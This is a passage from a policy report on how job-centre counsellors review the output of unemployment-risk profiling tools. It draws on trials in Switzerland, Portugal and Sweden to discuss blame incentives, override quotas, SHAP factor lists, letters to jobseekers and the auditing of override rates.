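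The forecasts were very poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the counsellors' own estimates. One cause was the short period of data collection. Arni and Schiprowski (2015) explain in *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung*, the official report on the pilot, that 90% of the unemployment spells in the data had not ended when researchers built the model, so they had to estimate the missing durations. Where the forecast stayed hidden, people with short forecasts left for a job within three months no more often than people with medium ones. Counsellors were therefore giving extra attention to people whom the software had wrongly labelled as easier cases.

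Counsellors did not think they had done this. In a survey for the official report, they told Arni and Schiprowski that the forecast had hardly influenced their decisions, including when to schedule appointments. Many saw the tool as a rival. An inspector studying how incentives affect reviewers would learn more from looking at what reviewers did than from asking them.

### A forecast as a benchmark

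Arni and Körtner attribute the result to how supervisors assign blame. Without a forecast, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether a jobseeker stayed unemployed for a long time because the case was hard or because the counsellor did too little. If the software had forecast 60 days, the long spell looks like the counsellor's fault.

In their model, a supervisor who sees a forecast of $p$ days expects the case to end within $\kappa p$ days, where $\kappa$ is the allowance the supervisor makes. The counsellor expects the person to be unemployed for $\tilde b$ days without extra help. Effort, $e$, runs from 0 to 1 and shortens this to $\tilde b(1-e)$ days. To stay within the benchmark, the counsellor needs an effort of at least

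$$e = 1-\frac{\kappa p}{\tilde b}$$

Let $\kappa$ be 1, and suppose the counsellor expects 100 days. If the forecast is 150 days, the counsellor needs no extra effort, since the case should end in time anyway. If it is 80 days, the counsellor needs enough effort to cut the expected spell by a fifth. Shorter forecasts therefore put more pressure on the counsellor, the reverse of what the service wanted.

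A forecast of 20 days would require the counsellor to cut the spell by four-fifths. In a second version of the model, which allows for luck, a counsellor gains little by trying to meet a target that seems out of reach. Effort reduces the risk of blame most when the counsellor expects the case to end at about the benchmark. Arni and Körtner therefore predict the strongest response where the forecast is short and the counsellor is optimistic. Their estimates imply that seeing the forecast made an early second meeting about 13 percentage points more likely in those cases. Seeing a short forecast made no difference where the counsellor's own estimate was middling.

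A Kentucky judge who followed the recommendation could point to it if things went wrong. The forecast gave a Fribourg counsellor almost the opposite of this protection, because it came with no recommended action and removed the excuse that the case was difficult. Many job-centre tools both protect counsellors from blame and expose them to it. A label such as "independent job search" recommends leaving the person alone and also implies that they will soon find work. If they don't, the counsellor can point to the recommendation, but a supervisor can point to the forecast. Neither study shows which would matter more.

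### Whether blame explains the result

Counsellors may instead have concentrated on easy cases to improve their results, which economists call cream-skimming. Swiss job centres do have a performance index. Half of it depends on how many days of benefit they pay, and the rest on long-term unemployment, people who exhaust their benefits and people who register again. In a 2013 survey that Arni and Körtner cite, 23% of counsellors had written targets linked to the index, and another 57% had supervisors who discussed performance with them informally.

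Arni and Körtner doubt this explanation because the index applied to every case. A counsellor who tended to pick easy cases could have used their own estimates, which were better than the software's. But where the forecast stayed hidden, counsellors did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work soon.

That is good evidence against a general habit of cream-skimming, but weaker evidence against cream-skimming that the forecast made possible. After one meeting, a counsellor may not trust their impression of someone until a second opinion confirms it, and counsellors rated 66% of the forecasts as realistic. This would also explain why the response was strongest when both estimates were short. Official guidelines may have hidden the habit too, since they required only one meeting every two months for the most employable people. Counsellors may even have believed that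 an early meeting does most good for someone who is nearly ready to start work, but the researchers had no data on such beliefs.

The blame explanation also depends on supervisors seeing the forecasts and using them to judge counsellors. Arni and Körtner state this as an assumption and do not report observing it. An experiment in Peru makes it more plausible that attaching a date to a case can change how hard officials work on it. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave suggested completion dates to cases at the country's environmental enforcement agency, and timely completion rose by about 4 percentage points. However, unlike those dates, which were openly targets, the Fribourg forecast was meant as information.

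Some of the detailed results don't fit the model well. When both the forecast and the counsellor's estimate were middling, seeing the forecast reduced early meetings by 7 points, although in the model a benchmark should only add a reason to make an effort. When the forecast was short but the counsellor was less optimistic, people found work sooner without any increase in early meetings. These subgroups are small, so both results may be due to chance.

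Across all 5,806 people in the pilot, Arni and Schiprowski found no significant effect on finding work. An effect appeared only among those who registered from October 2013, after further training had raised counsellors' participation. That is a sensible reason to study the later group, but Arni did not register the trial until June 2026, so the choice was not publicly recorded in advance. Körtner and Arni presented several possible mechanisms in *Algorithmic Predictions and Bureaucratic Behavior Adjustment* at a 2024 conference, and the blame model was an explanation for results they already had.

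A new trial could test whether fear of blame drives the extra effort. Every counsellor would see the forecasts, but supervisors would see them for only a random half of cases, and counsellors would know which half. If fear of blame is the cause, the extra effort should mostly disappear in cases where supervisors cannot see the forecast.

### Who sees the forecast

The evidence behind the choices open to a designer is uneven.

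| Choice | Basis for the expected effect |
|---|---|
| Attaching a recommendation to a score | Tested: policy change in Kentucky, 2011–2013 (Albright) |
| Showing counsellors a forecast for each person | Tested: randomised trial in Fribourg, 2013–2014 (Arni and Körtner) |
| Giving no recommendation in uncertain cases | Theory (McLaughlin and Spiess) |
| Keeping individual forecasts from supervisors | Inference from the Fribourg model |
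| Judging reviewers on their reasoning | Inference |
| Protecting reasoned overrides | Inference from the four outcomes |
| Setting override quotas | Inference from error rates |

If the blame explanation is right, a service should let counsellors see individual forecasts but keep them from the supervisors who appraise counsellors. Supervisors have a good reason to want the forecasts, because it is unfair to compare counsellors without considering how hard their clients are to place. They could instead see expected and actual results compared across a counsellor's whole caseload, which would put much less pressure on the counsellor over any one case. This works only if the forecasts are reasonably accurate. The Fribourg forecasts were not, so a supervisor who used them to judge counsellors would have been rewarding luck.

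Services could also show jobseekers the forecast. *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling* (Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen, 2024) found that jobseekers in Denmark became significantly more likely to leave unemployment when the service told them they were at high risk of staying in it. Because the service told them directly, it did not have to rely on counsellors to pass on the warning. The result does not show how counsellors behave when clients can use the forecast to hold them to account.

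### What managers judge reviewers on

Rewarding counsellors for agreeing with the system is a bad idea, even though agreement is easy to count. It has the same effect as adding blame for overriding, and a counsellor can earn the most by always agreeing without assessing anything. Even an informal ranking of staff by override rate could have this effect if everyone knows which end the manager prefers.

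Judging reviewers on individual outcomes can be unfair, even though outcomes are what the service cares about. In job centres, individual outcomes depend heavily on luck, and managers see some errors far more easily than others. Letting a client search alone looks like a mistake if they are still unemployed a year later, whereas sending a client to a course they didn't need looks like a success if they find work. Fear of visible failure will therefore push counsellors to assign more courses, whatever the system recommends. Outcomes are more informative across hundreds of cases, provided that counsellors have comparable clients.

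The third possibility is to judge the reasoning. A senior colleague reads a sample of cases without knowing how they turned out, and asks whether each decision made sense given what the counsellor knew at the time. The sample should include agreements as well as overrides, because scrutinising only overrides will discourage counsellors from disagreeing. This takes more staff time than counting, and it can favour people who write well. But counsellors can still get credit when they were right to override and the case turned out badly through bad luck.

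### Protection for reasoned overrides

A service can reduce the imbalance in blame by promising not to hold a bad outcome against a counsellor who recorded a sensible reason for an override. Suppose that in the invented example this promise cuts the blame for a mistaken override from 10 points to 1, the same as for following a wrong recommendation. The counsellor's threshold then falls from about 68% to 55%, almost exactly where the service wants it.

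Too much protection would cause the opposite problem. If managers stopped blaming counsellors for mistaken overrides and gave 10 points of blame for following a wrong recommendation, the threshold would drop to about 37%, and counsellors would override recommendations they thought were probably right. A service might end up with these incentives after a scandal in which staff had trusted a faulty system, so it should give reasoned agreement the same protection.

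Article 14(4)(d) does not cover what happens to reviewers after they override a system. Article 26(2) comes closer, because it requires that they have authority and support. An inspector could check whether appraisal criteria protect reasoned overrides, but counsellors will probably pay more attention to how managers treated the last colleague whose override went badly.

### Override quotas

A service accused of rubber-stamping may be tempted to require a minimum number of overrides, especially since a very low override rate makes it harder to argue under the GDPR that people are making the decisions. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the service requires counsellors to override 10%. In 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer who corrected all 50 errors would have to overturn 50 correct recommendations to meet the quota, leaving the service with as many errors as if there had been no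 review.

Real reviewers would do worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. If counsellors overrode a tool that is wrong 32% of the time in 100 more cases chosen at random, they would correct about 32 errors and create about 68.

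Counsellors could also meet a quota by changing categories that do not affect the help a person gets. A maximum would be no better, because it would stop counsellors from correcting a model that had begun to fail when their objections mattered most, for instance after a large local employer closed. An unusual override rate is still a useful reason to examine a sample of cases to see whether the overrides were any good, as long as counsellors have no target to hit.

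## Choosing what reviewers are shown

Counsellors who have no reason to fear overriding a tool still need reasons to do so, and many of those reasons have to come from what they see on the screen. Employment services differ in what they show. The tool Sweden used in 2022 showed counsellors a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors, but not the jobseeker's estimated chance of finding work. In a Portuguese trial in 2019 and 2020, every counsellor saw a risk category and a probability, and about half also saw a list of six factors.

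The table lists the main options. Most of its entries are inferences, because few of these displays have been properly tested in a job centre.

| What the screen shows | What a reviewer can do with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Category, such as "bottom group" | Decide quickly | Hides how close the case was to a cut-off |
| Numerical score, such as 23% | Spot near misses | Looks more exact than it is |
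| Uncertainty, such as a range of 15% to 35% | See when the data do not settle the category | Gives an excuse to dismiss any score |
| Contributing factors | Compare the model's inputs with what the jobseeker says | Reviewers may take the factors for causes |
| Known weaknesses, such as "ignores job offers" | Know what to ask | Reviewers soon stop reading a permanent warning |
| Past accuracy, such as "37 of every 100 flags were right" | Decide how much weight a flag deserves | One overall percentage can flatter the model |

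Marta's 23% is her estimated chance of finding work, and the range in the third row shows how uncertain that estimate is. Her cut-off was 25%, well inside the invented range of 15% to 35%, so a counsellor who saw the range would know that the model gave little basis for placing her in one group rather than the other. A service could also show how many of several equally good models would have put her in the bottom group, since the German models of Bach and colleagues often classified the same person differently.

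Designers who want to explain a score usually choose the option in the fourth row. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, and software that lists contributing factors is free and easy to add. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) criticise much research on such methods for ignoring what people need in real decisions (*Explainable machine learning for public policy*).

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

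SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a popular method of producing these lists. It takes the difference between the model's prediction for one jobseeker and its average prediction for everybody, and divides that difference among the facts about the jobseeker. It does this using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model predicts Marta's risk of long-term unemployment from three facts: she is 52, her last qualification is 30 years old, and her region has few vacancies. In this example, with invented numbers, the average risk is 20% and hers is 44%, so SHAP divides the 24-percentage-point difference among the three facts. This requires estimating what the model would predict, on average, given only some of the facts.

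| Facts the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Age | 32% |
| Qualification | 30% |
| Region | 24% |
| Age and qualification | 36% |
| Age and region | 38% |
| Qualification and region | 36% |
| All three | 44% |

How much her age adds depends on what the model already has. If age comes first, it raises the prediction from 20% to 32%, which is 12 points. After the qualification it adds only 6 points, after the region 14, and after both of the others 8. Three facts can arrive in six different orders. Age comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two, so its average contribution is

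$$\frac{12+12+6+14+8+8}{6}=10$$

The same calculation gives 8 points to the old qualification and 6 to the region, and the three add up to 24. With $n$ facts, the general formula for the credit that fact $i$ receives is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of the other facts, $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the model has only the facts in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

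### Why the factors are not causes

Marta's list explains why the model produced 44%. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) warn against reading such a list as an account of causes, such as concluding that her age accounts for 10 points of her difficulty in finding work. The model has only learned which facts tend to go together with long unemployment. If Marta finishes her payroll certificate, the model's figure will fall, but her real chances may improve by more than that or not at all, because people who take courses at 52 may have differed from others their age before they enrolled.

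The credit also depends on which other facts the designer included. Older people tend to have older qualifications, so age and qualifications share credit. Suppose the designer deletes the qualification field, and the new model predicts what the old one predicted on average for people who match on the remaining facts. Marta's risk becomes 38%, and age now gets 13 points instead of 10, although nothing about Marta or the labour market has changed. For the same reason, a list can make discrimination harder to see. If a model includes gender as well as career breaks and part-time work, those two may get much of the credit that would otherwise go to gender.

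Another difficulty is that the 24 points are measured from the average prediction, which may not match any actual jobseeker. If a counsellor instead compares Marta with the clients they saw this morning, a factor that "raises" the risk on the screen may look irrelevant to them.

### The Portuguese experiment

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, tested such a list in six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. They say only that the service is in the European Union, but Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, identify it as Portugal's IEFP.

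The model combined many decision trees and used 95 facts, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre. When somebody registered, the counsellor ran the model and saw whether the person's risk of being unemployed for a year or more was low, medium or high, along with the estimated probability. Under the service's rules, counsellors also saw an older model's assessment. The 79 counsellors in three centres were also shown six factors selected using SHAP values, while the 77 in the other three centres were not. A high rating came with the six factors that had raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. The counsellor then kept or replaced the rating and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

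The researchers wanted to know what happens when a list contradicts what counsellors believe. To find a contradiction, they used data from the centres without lists. They looked at which facts tended to accompany a high rating from the model, and which tended to accompany counsellors raising or lowering a rating. College education stood out because the model associated it with a higher risk, whereas counsellors tended to lower the ratings of people who had it.

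The main analysis covers 5,728 high-risk predictions. When college education was not among the six listed factors, final assessments were right 3.5 percentage points less often in centres with lists than in centres without them. When it was listed, the gap was 10.4 points wider. For centres without lists, this comparison used cases in which college education would have been listed.

A second analysis separated the ratings that counsellors kept from those they changed. The next table, calculated from its published coefficients, shows how often final assessments were right, in percentage points above or below the first cell.

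| What the counsellor did | College education among the six factors | Centres without lists | Centres with lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating | No | 0 | −2.4 |
| Kept the high rating | Yes | −0.9 | −8.2 |
| Changed it | No | −43.3 | −41.0 |
| Changed it | Yes | −16.5 | −35.7 |

Overrides were correct much less often than agreements in every column. But in the centres without lists, overrides in the college cases were correct about 27 points more often than other overrides. Counsellors there seem to have had some ability to pick out the graduates who would find work. In the centres with lists, the difference was only about 5 points.

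Wan and colleagues suggest that the list drew attention to the disputed factor and away from everything else. A counsellor who reads that a degree has raised someone's risk may think this absurd and lower the rating, without considering that the person has been out of work several times. The experiment did not measure what counsellors paid attention to, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The list may also have changed which ratings counsellors chose to override, in which case the bottom rows of the table compare different kinds of people. This would not affect the overall fall of 10.4 points.

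Showing college education on the list raised counsellors' confidence by 0.17 points on a five-point scale when they kept the rating, and lowered it by 0.16 points when they changed it. Counsellors were therefore a little less sure of themselves in the cases where the list did most damage. A service could send low-confidence overrides to a colleague to review, but such a small difference would not identify many of the bad overrides.

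### How far to trust the result

The experiment involved 156 counsellors and thousands of jobseekers, but the researchers randomised only six centres. There are 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three. Even if the actual division produced the largest effect of all 20, a test that reshuffled whole centres would put the probability of getting that result by chance at one in 20. Wan and colleagues report a much smaller probability, but do not mention adjusting for the staff and local employers that jobseekers in the same centre share.

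Their method removes any constant difference between the two groups of centres, such as one group having better counsellors, but not a difference that affects only graduates. If a large employer of graduates closed in 2020 in the same town as one of the three centres with lists, overrides for graduates would have gone wrong there regardless of what the screen showed. Every jobseeker's first year also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have hit the six areas differently.

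The researchers identified the conflict over college education after the trial, by comparing two lists of nine factors. They used only the centres without lists to find it, which gave some protection against picking the most striking result, but a fresh trial would be much better evidence. The published result also concerns only one factor and one type of rating. Other surprising factors might be harmless, and some might even help, because a surprise can prompt a counsellor to check a fact that turns out to be wrong. Wan and colleagues accept that a clash between counsellor and model can improve decisions when the counsellor has information the model lacks, and that a service cannot tell in advance which kind of clash it will get.

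The finding still shows that a factor list can plausibly make reviewers perform worse, so designers should not count showing one as evidence of better oversight.

### The team's other papers

An earlier paper by researchers from the same team, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), reached a milder conclusion about the same trial. It reported that explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. Bell and colleagues cite it as finding a "somewhat negative effect" on quality. Both descriptions are consistent with the later paper if the lists had little effect in most cases but did real harm in a few. An evaluation that reported only the average could easily obscure this pattern.

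Wan and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the listed factors agreed with counsellors' own views instead of conflicting with them. They identified the seven facts that best predicted counsellors' final assessments, including age, earlier long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration benefit. When at least four of the seven appeared on the list, confidence was 0.28 points higher than when none did, after allowing for the same difference in centres without lists. The gap was only 0.03 points when the comparison group included cases with one or two matches. The researchers call the higher confidence confirmation bias, because a familiar list seems to confirm what the counsellor already believed. They worry that when money is short and two jobseekers have the same high rating, the last course place may go to the one whose listed factors match the counsellor's own theory.

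The confidence results from the two papers are hard to combine. In the 2022 analysis, counsellors who lowered a rating were slightly more confident when the list contained facts that usually led them to lower ratings, including college education. In the 2024 analysis, counsellors who changed a high rating were less confident when college education appeared. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the samples and the sets of facts differ, but a designer should put little weight on either.

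The 2022 paper also gives some indication of the counsellors' own rules. They tended to raise the risk ratings of people from outside the EU and people who had left school after ninth grade, and to lower those of former students. Some of this may have reflected sound local knowledge. But a service would want to know if counsellors were raising ratings by nationality, and a list of the model's factors would not show this because it explains only the model's part of the decision.

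*Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) combines several research methods to study how counsellors felt about the tool and how far they became detached from their decisions or stayed attached to them. It concludes that a public agency will find it complicated to achieve the promised benefits of data-driven decisions. The 2021 paper likewise describes a mixture of trust, aversion to the algorithm and professional rules of thumb. The 2024 paper gives no override rate, so readers cannot work out how many of the 5,728 high ratings counsellors changed.

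MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (2021) describes work with child-welfare screeners, who cared less about how the model worked than about why its prediction differed from their intuition. Such differences also caused trouble in Portugal. A bare list of factors, showing for example that a degree raised the risk, confirms to a counsellor that the prediction differs from her own view but gives her no reason to think it might be right. Wan and colleagues want counsellors to learn how the model was trained and why it might link college education to long unemployment. The screen could add, for instance, that graduates who register at job centres are not typical of all graduates. Nobody has tested whether such a note would have prevented the fall in accuracy.

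### What Swedish jobseekers were told

Jobseekers need explanations too, and Sweden's service sent these by letter. Berman (2024) analysed the letters in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, using material gathered between 2021 and 2023, during the first version of the Prepare and Match scheme. The service automatically sent a letter to people it accepted, but gave written reasons to those it turned down only if they asked.

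The letter said that the service had used statistics to assess how near the person was to the job market, and named four factors. In one example, these were length of unemployment, earlier unemployment, city of residence and working time. The letter gave no values for the factors and did not say whether each one counted for or against the person. Software wrote the text from a template, and the service told counsellors not to change it.

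The length of unemployment always came first. The software ranked the other factors with LIME, which builds a simple model that behaves roughly like the real one for similar people, then reads off the simple model's weights. LIME can produce different results for the same prediction, and the factors it ranks highest often differ from those that comparable methods rank highest.

Even a correct ranking of the factors could mislead. The neural network estimated the chance of finding a job, and separate cut-offs combined that estimate with the length of unemployment. In Berman's example, the rules class a 50-year-old who has an estimated 40% chance and has been unemployed for two weeks as too near to the job market for the scheme. If age had lowered the estimate a lot, the letter would list it among the reasons for this decision, although it had made the decision less likely. The letter also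 left out the cut-offs, which the service adjusted partly to keep numbers within budget. A change in the cut-offs could make someone who was "too near to the job market" in May suitable in June, even if nothing in their life had changed.

Counsellors saw ten factors of the same kind and did not find them much clearer. In an official evaluation that Berman quotes, they said it was sometimes impossible to tell what had been decisive.

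### Contesting a decision and finding an error

To contest a decision, a person needs to know which facts the service relied on, how it weighed them and what would have led to a different result. Berman contrasts the job-centre letters with a model decision from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. In it, the agency told a recipient that they had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, that it took this as a sign of improved capacity for work, and that it was therefore reducing their benefit. The recipient could reply that the hours were wrong or that working those hours proved nothing about their health.

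The first part of such an explanation also helps reviewers. If the screen and the letter both state that Marta's last job ended ten years ago, either she or her counsellor can spot the mistake, which the label "employment history" alone would not reveal. The jobseeker is probably better at catching wrong inputs because she knows her own past.

Their needs differ in other ways. Marta will object to an error that denies her help, but people rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour. Someone the model wrongly rates as high-risk might be glad of the course place. A service that relies on objections to find errors will therefore mainly find those that deny people help. People can also differ in what they find helpful. Bell and colleagues point out that a Portuguese jobseeker might want to appeal against a low-risk rating to get better support, yet the designers of the explanations had considered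 developers, policymakers and counsellors but not jobseekers.

Marta would find it very useful to know what would change her result. She might learn that moving to another region would put her in the middle group, or that she missed that group by two points. This does little to help her counsellor judge whether the rating is right. The counsellor needs information about many people, such as how often the tool is wrong about bookkeepers over 50, which would be of limited use to Marta in an appeal. The Irish research institute NERI (2026) observes that the human in Article 14 is largely the professional, and that the citizen is mostly absent from the practical arrangements for oversight. A designer who builds only what that article requires may well produce a display for the counsellor and none for Marta.

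A simpler model would help both of them. Berman reports that the Swedish service tried a linear model, which adds up points for each fact, and found it 66% accurate, against 68% for the neural network in use. A small decision tree combined with six linear models reached 74%. With a linear model, the letter could state that long unemployment had added five points to someone's need for support and that good local vacancies had subtracted three. These would be the model's real weights, not an approximation, but they would still not be causes. If a linear model gave graduates extra points for risk, counsellors would presumably find that as strange as the Portuguese counsellors did.

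Berman's proposed letter ends with the counsellor stating that they agree with the assessment, and the service would use the letter only when they do. That would be a real improvement on a template that attributes reasons to the counsellor that they did not give, provided the counsellor has to choose the sentence and the software does not insert it by default.

### Telling counsellors who was right

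The Portuguese counsellors never learned whether their assessments had been correct. Wan and colleagues see this as one reason why the two sides continued to disagree, since a counsellor who believes graduates find work quickly, and hears nothing more about them, has no reason to change their mind. The 2022 paper suggests regularly showing counsellors the facts of past cases and their outcomes.

A feedback system could start with the cases where counsellors disagreed with the tool. Suppose that in one region the tool rated 200 graduates as high-risk, and counsellors kept 150 of the ratings and lowered 50. A year later, 90 of the 150 and 30 of the 50 have become long-term unemployed, which is 60% of each group. The counsellors were right about 20 of the 50 people whose ratings they lowered, the number expected if they had picked those people at random. If only 15 of the 50 had become long-term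 unemployed, 70% of the overrides would have been right, and the model's designers could learn from them.

Figures for a single counsellor would be far less reliable. A counsellor who was right in six out of ten overrides could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The service should therefore pool the numbers by type of case and by office, and give individual counsellors their own cases to reflect on, without a score. Managers who appraise counsellors should not see these individual results, for the reasons given in the discussion of blame.

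A service doesn't need to wait a year to check every decision. If a counsellor overrides the system because someone like Marta has been promised a job, the service can check after a couple of months whether she started work. It could send each counsellor a short monthly list of such cases, showing the counsellor's first judgement, the system's recommendation, the final decision and the result so far. The cases should be chosen at random, not because they are memorable, and should include agreements with the system as well as overrides.

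It should also show what help each person received, so that counsellors do not mistake successful help for a false alarm, a problem Sweden's service faced in 2014. The Portuguese accuracy figures are similarly ambiguous because an assessment could influence the support that followed. Feedback would be easier to interpret in a service like Bulgaria's, where jobseekers in different categories received much the same help.

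### Testing a display before use

None of these studies planted known mistakes to see whether an explanation helped people find them. The Portuguese trial measured the accuracy of forecasts, which depends heavily on luck. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) tested understanding by giving 43 people without technical training 36 short questions and answers about the data, workings, use and context of Austria's algorithm. People working alone studied the material more closely and did better on the tasks, while groups were better at exchanging arguments about whether to introduce the system. Someone can understand how an algorithm works and still miss a wrong date in a record, so a service has to test directly whether people catch such mistakes. The following procedure would take each counsellor about two hours.

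1. Before counsellors see how the model works, ask them which facts raise or lower the risk of long-term unemployment. Compare their answers with the model's patterns. This reveals conflicts like the one over college education in advance.
2. Collect old cases with known outcomes, including plenty with the conflicting facts. Put a known mistake into some of them, such as a wrong end date for the last job, and leave the rest alone.
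3. Show each counsellor some cases with the factor list and some with only the score, choosing at random which case gets which display.
4. Record the final assessment, the reason, the time taken and the counsellor's confidence.
5. Ask a few questions about meaning, for instance whether the list shows that a course would improve Marta's chances. (It doesn't.)
6. Show the jobseeker's version to jobseekers, and see whether they can find a planted mistake in a record and explain how they would challenge it.

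If 60 counsellors each reviewed 24 cases, six of them with planted mistakes, they would have 180 chances to catch a mistake under each display. That is roughly enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%.

A display that helps reviewers catch more mistakes can still make decisions worse if it also leads them to override more correct recommendations. Suppose reviewers who see only the score catch 50% of mistakes and wrongly override 5% of correct recommendations, while those who see the factor list catch 65% and wrongly override 12%. If one recommendation in ten is wrong in everyday use, the error rate after review is 9.5% with the score alone and 14.3% with the list. The list would be better only if more than about 32% of recommendations were wrong. Because a quarter of the test cases contain mistakes, the service has to recalculate the result using its real error rate before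 choosing. It should also check the results separately for cases with conflicting facts, since the Portuguese harm was concentrated in such cases.

A display that passes can go to a live trial. The Portuguese team could not randomise individual counsellors for technical reasons, but a service that builds its own software can avoid this problem by adding a switch for each user. Randomising 156 counsellors instead of six centres would make chance differences between the two groups much smaller, although colleagues who share an office may still look at each other's screens.

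## Auditing overrides

A display that passes its trial can still fail a year later, once counsellors have grown used to it or the service has re-estimated the model. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but it gives no method for checking the people who review the output. An audit of overrides can check them by comparing what the system recommended with what counsellors decided, testing whether counsellors notice mistakes, and trying to estimate whether their overrides did any good.

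### What regulators recommend

Three data protection authorities have published relevant advice since 2025. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that the EU's own institutions record and analyse every override, sample their decision logs, insert artificial anomalies, and commission independent audits that cover the reviewers as well as the software. The EDPS intends it for self-assessment and warns that it is not a formal test of compliance.

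*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests tracking overrides, complaints and objections. It also proposes "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading data or wrong outputs. The authority announced its final guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (July 2025).

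In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is consulting on guidance about such decisions, which will inform a statutory code of practice. One chapter, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), advises organisations to record how a person reviewed a decision and to analyse the results of reviews that people request. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO already wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

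The EDPS proposes override frequency and error detection as performance indicators but sets no target for either, so auditors have to work out what the figures mean. The six steps below combine the regulators' advice with lessons from the Swedish data. No job centre has tested them as a whole.

### Step 1: keep a usable record

| What to store for each case | What an auditor could not otherwise tell |
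|---|---|
| The output as the counsellor saw it, with the model version and cut-offs | Which rules the counsellor was disagreeing with |
| The inputs before and after any correction | Whether the counsellor steered the result |
| The counsellor's own view, if the service asks for it first | Whether agreement was deference |
| The final decision | Whether a missing course place was an override or a delay |
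| The reason | Whether private information played a part |
| The time spent | Whether anyone could have read the case |
| The later outcome and any help received | Whether the forecast came true, and under what conditions |

The record should include the cut-off that applied to each case, because services change their cut-offs. Until 8 September 2022, the Swedish service raised its cut-off for people who had been unemployed for more than 250 days. From that date, it did so after 180 days. An auditor who applied the new rule to cases from August would mistake some decisions that followed the old rule for overrides.

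In the Swedish study, *Prediction versus discretion*, the service's data included every recommendation but had no field for the counsellor's decision, so Rambjer had to infer it. If the tool recommended job-search assistance, Rambjer assumed that the counsellor had agreed unless a reason for disagreeing was recorded. In most other cases, Rambjer counted people as assigned to a programme if they started one within three months, and otherwise as searching alone. So if the tool recommended a training course and the counsellor agreed, but the course began in the fourth month, the data would show an override.

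Outcome data should come from a source that the service does not maintain, since staff had failed to enter many jobs in the Swedish register. Rambjer used payroll tax records and counted people as in full-time work if they earned at least 75% of the minimum wage agreed for retail.

The automatic logs that the AI Act requires can supply the system's half of the record if they share a case number with the counsellor's half. The service should copy the matched records to an audit file before deleting the logs, and keep them there until the outcomes are known.

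This file is also a detailed record of how each counsellor works. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. It cites an account from the Polish pilot, in which a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool told staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

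A service can reduce this fear by giving the audit to a team outside the counsellors' line of management, replacing names with codes, and reporting results to managers by office. It should agree beforehand with staff representatives on when the team may identify someone, for instance if it suspects fraud. Times need particular care because a manager who can see each counsellor's times could easily turn them into a speed target. Reporting by office would still give senior managers the indicators that EDPS wants them to see, without creating an unofficial override quota for each counsellor.

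### Step 2: work out what the override rate rules out

An override rate does not show how many errors reviewers corrected, but it does set a maximum. As before, $e$ is the system's error rate, $s$ the share of errors that reviewers correct, and $f$ the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly override. The override rate, $r$, is then

$$r = e \cdot s + (1-e)f$$

The last term cannot be less than zero, so

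$$s \le \frac{r}{e}$$

Polish counsellors overrode about 0.6% of recommendations, or six in every 1,000. Even if every override corrected an error, they corrected only six of 320 errors (1.9%) if the system was wrong 32% of the time, like the Swedish tool. If it was wrong 5% of the time, they corrected six of 50 (12%). Nobody knows how often the Polish formula was wrong, but unless errors were very rare, counsellors left nearly all of them uncorrected.

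This doesn't prove that the counsellors were careless, because the maximum applies to all errors, including forecasts that failed through bad luck. If only 1% of the recommendations contained a mistake anyone could have seen, a rate of 0.6% would be compatible with counsellors catching as many as 60% of them.

A high override rate also implies a minimum number of mistaken overrides. If the share of recommendations that reviewers override ($r$) is larger than the share that are wrong ($e$), reviewers must have overridden a correct recommendation in at least $r-e$ of cases. Counsellors in Catalonia changed the group that their system assigned in 20% of cases. If the system was wrong in 10% of cases, at least half of those changes were mistakes.

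The same override rate can result from excellent or terrible review. Suppose two offices use a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, and both override 10% of its recommendations. The first office's overrides all correct errors, leaving none, while the second's all replace correct recommendations with wrong ones, doubling the error rate to 20%.

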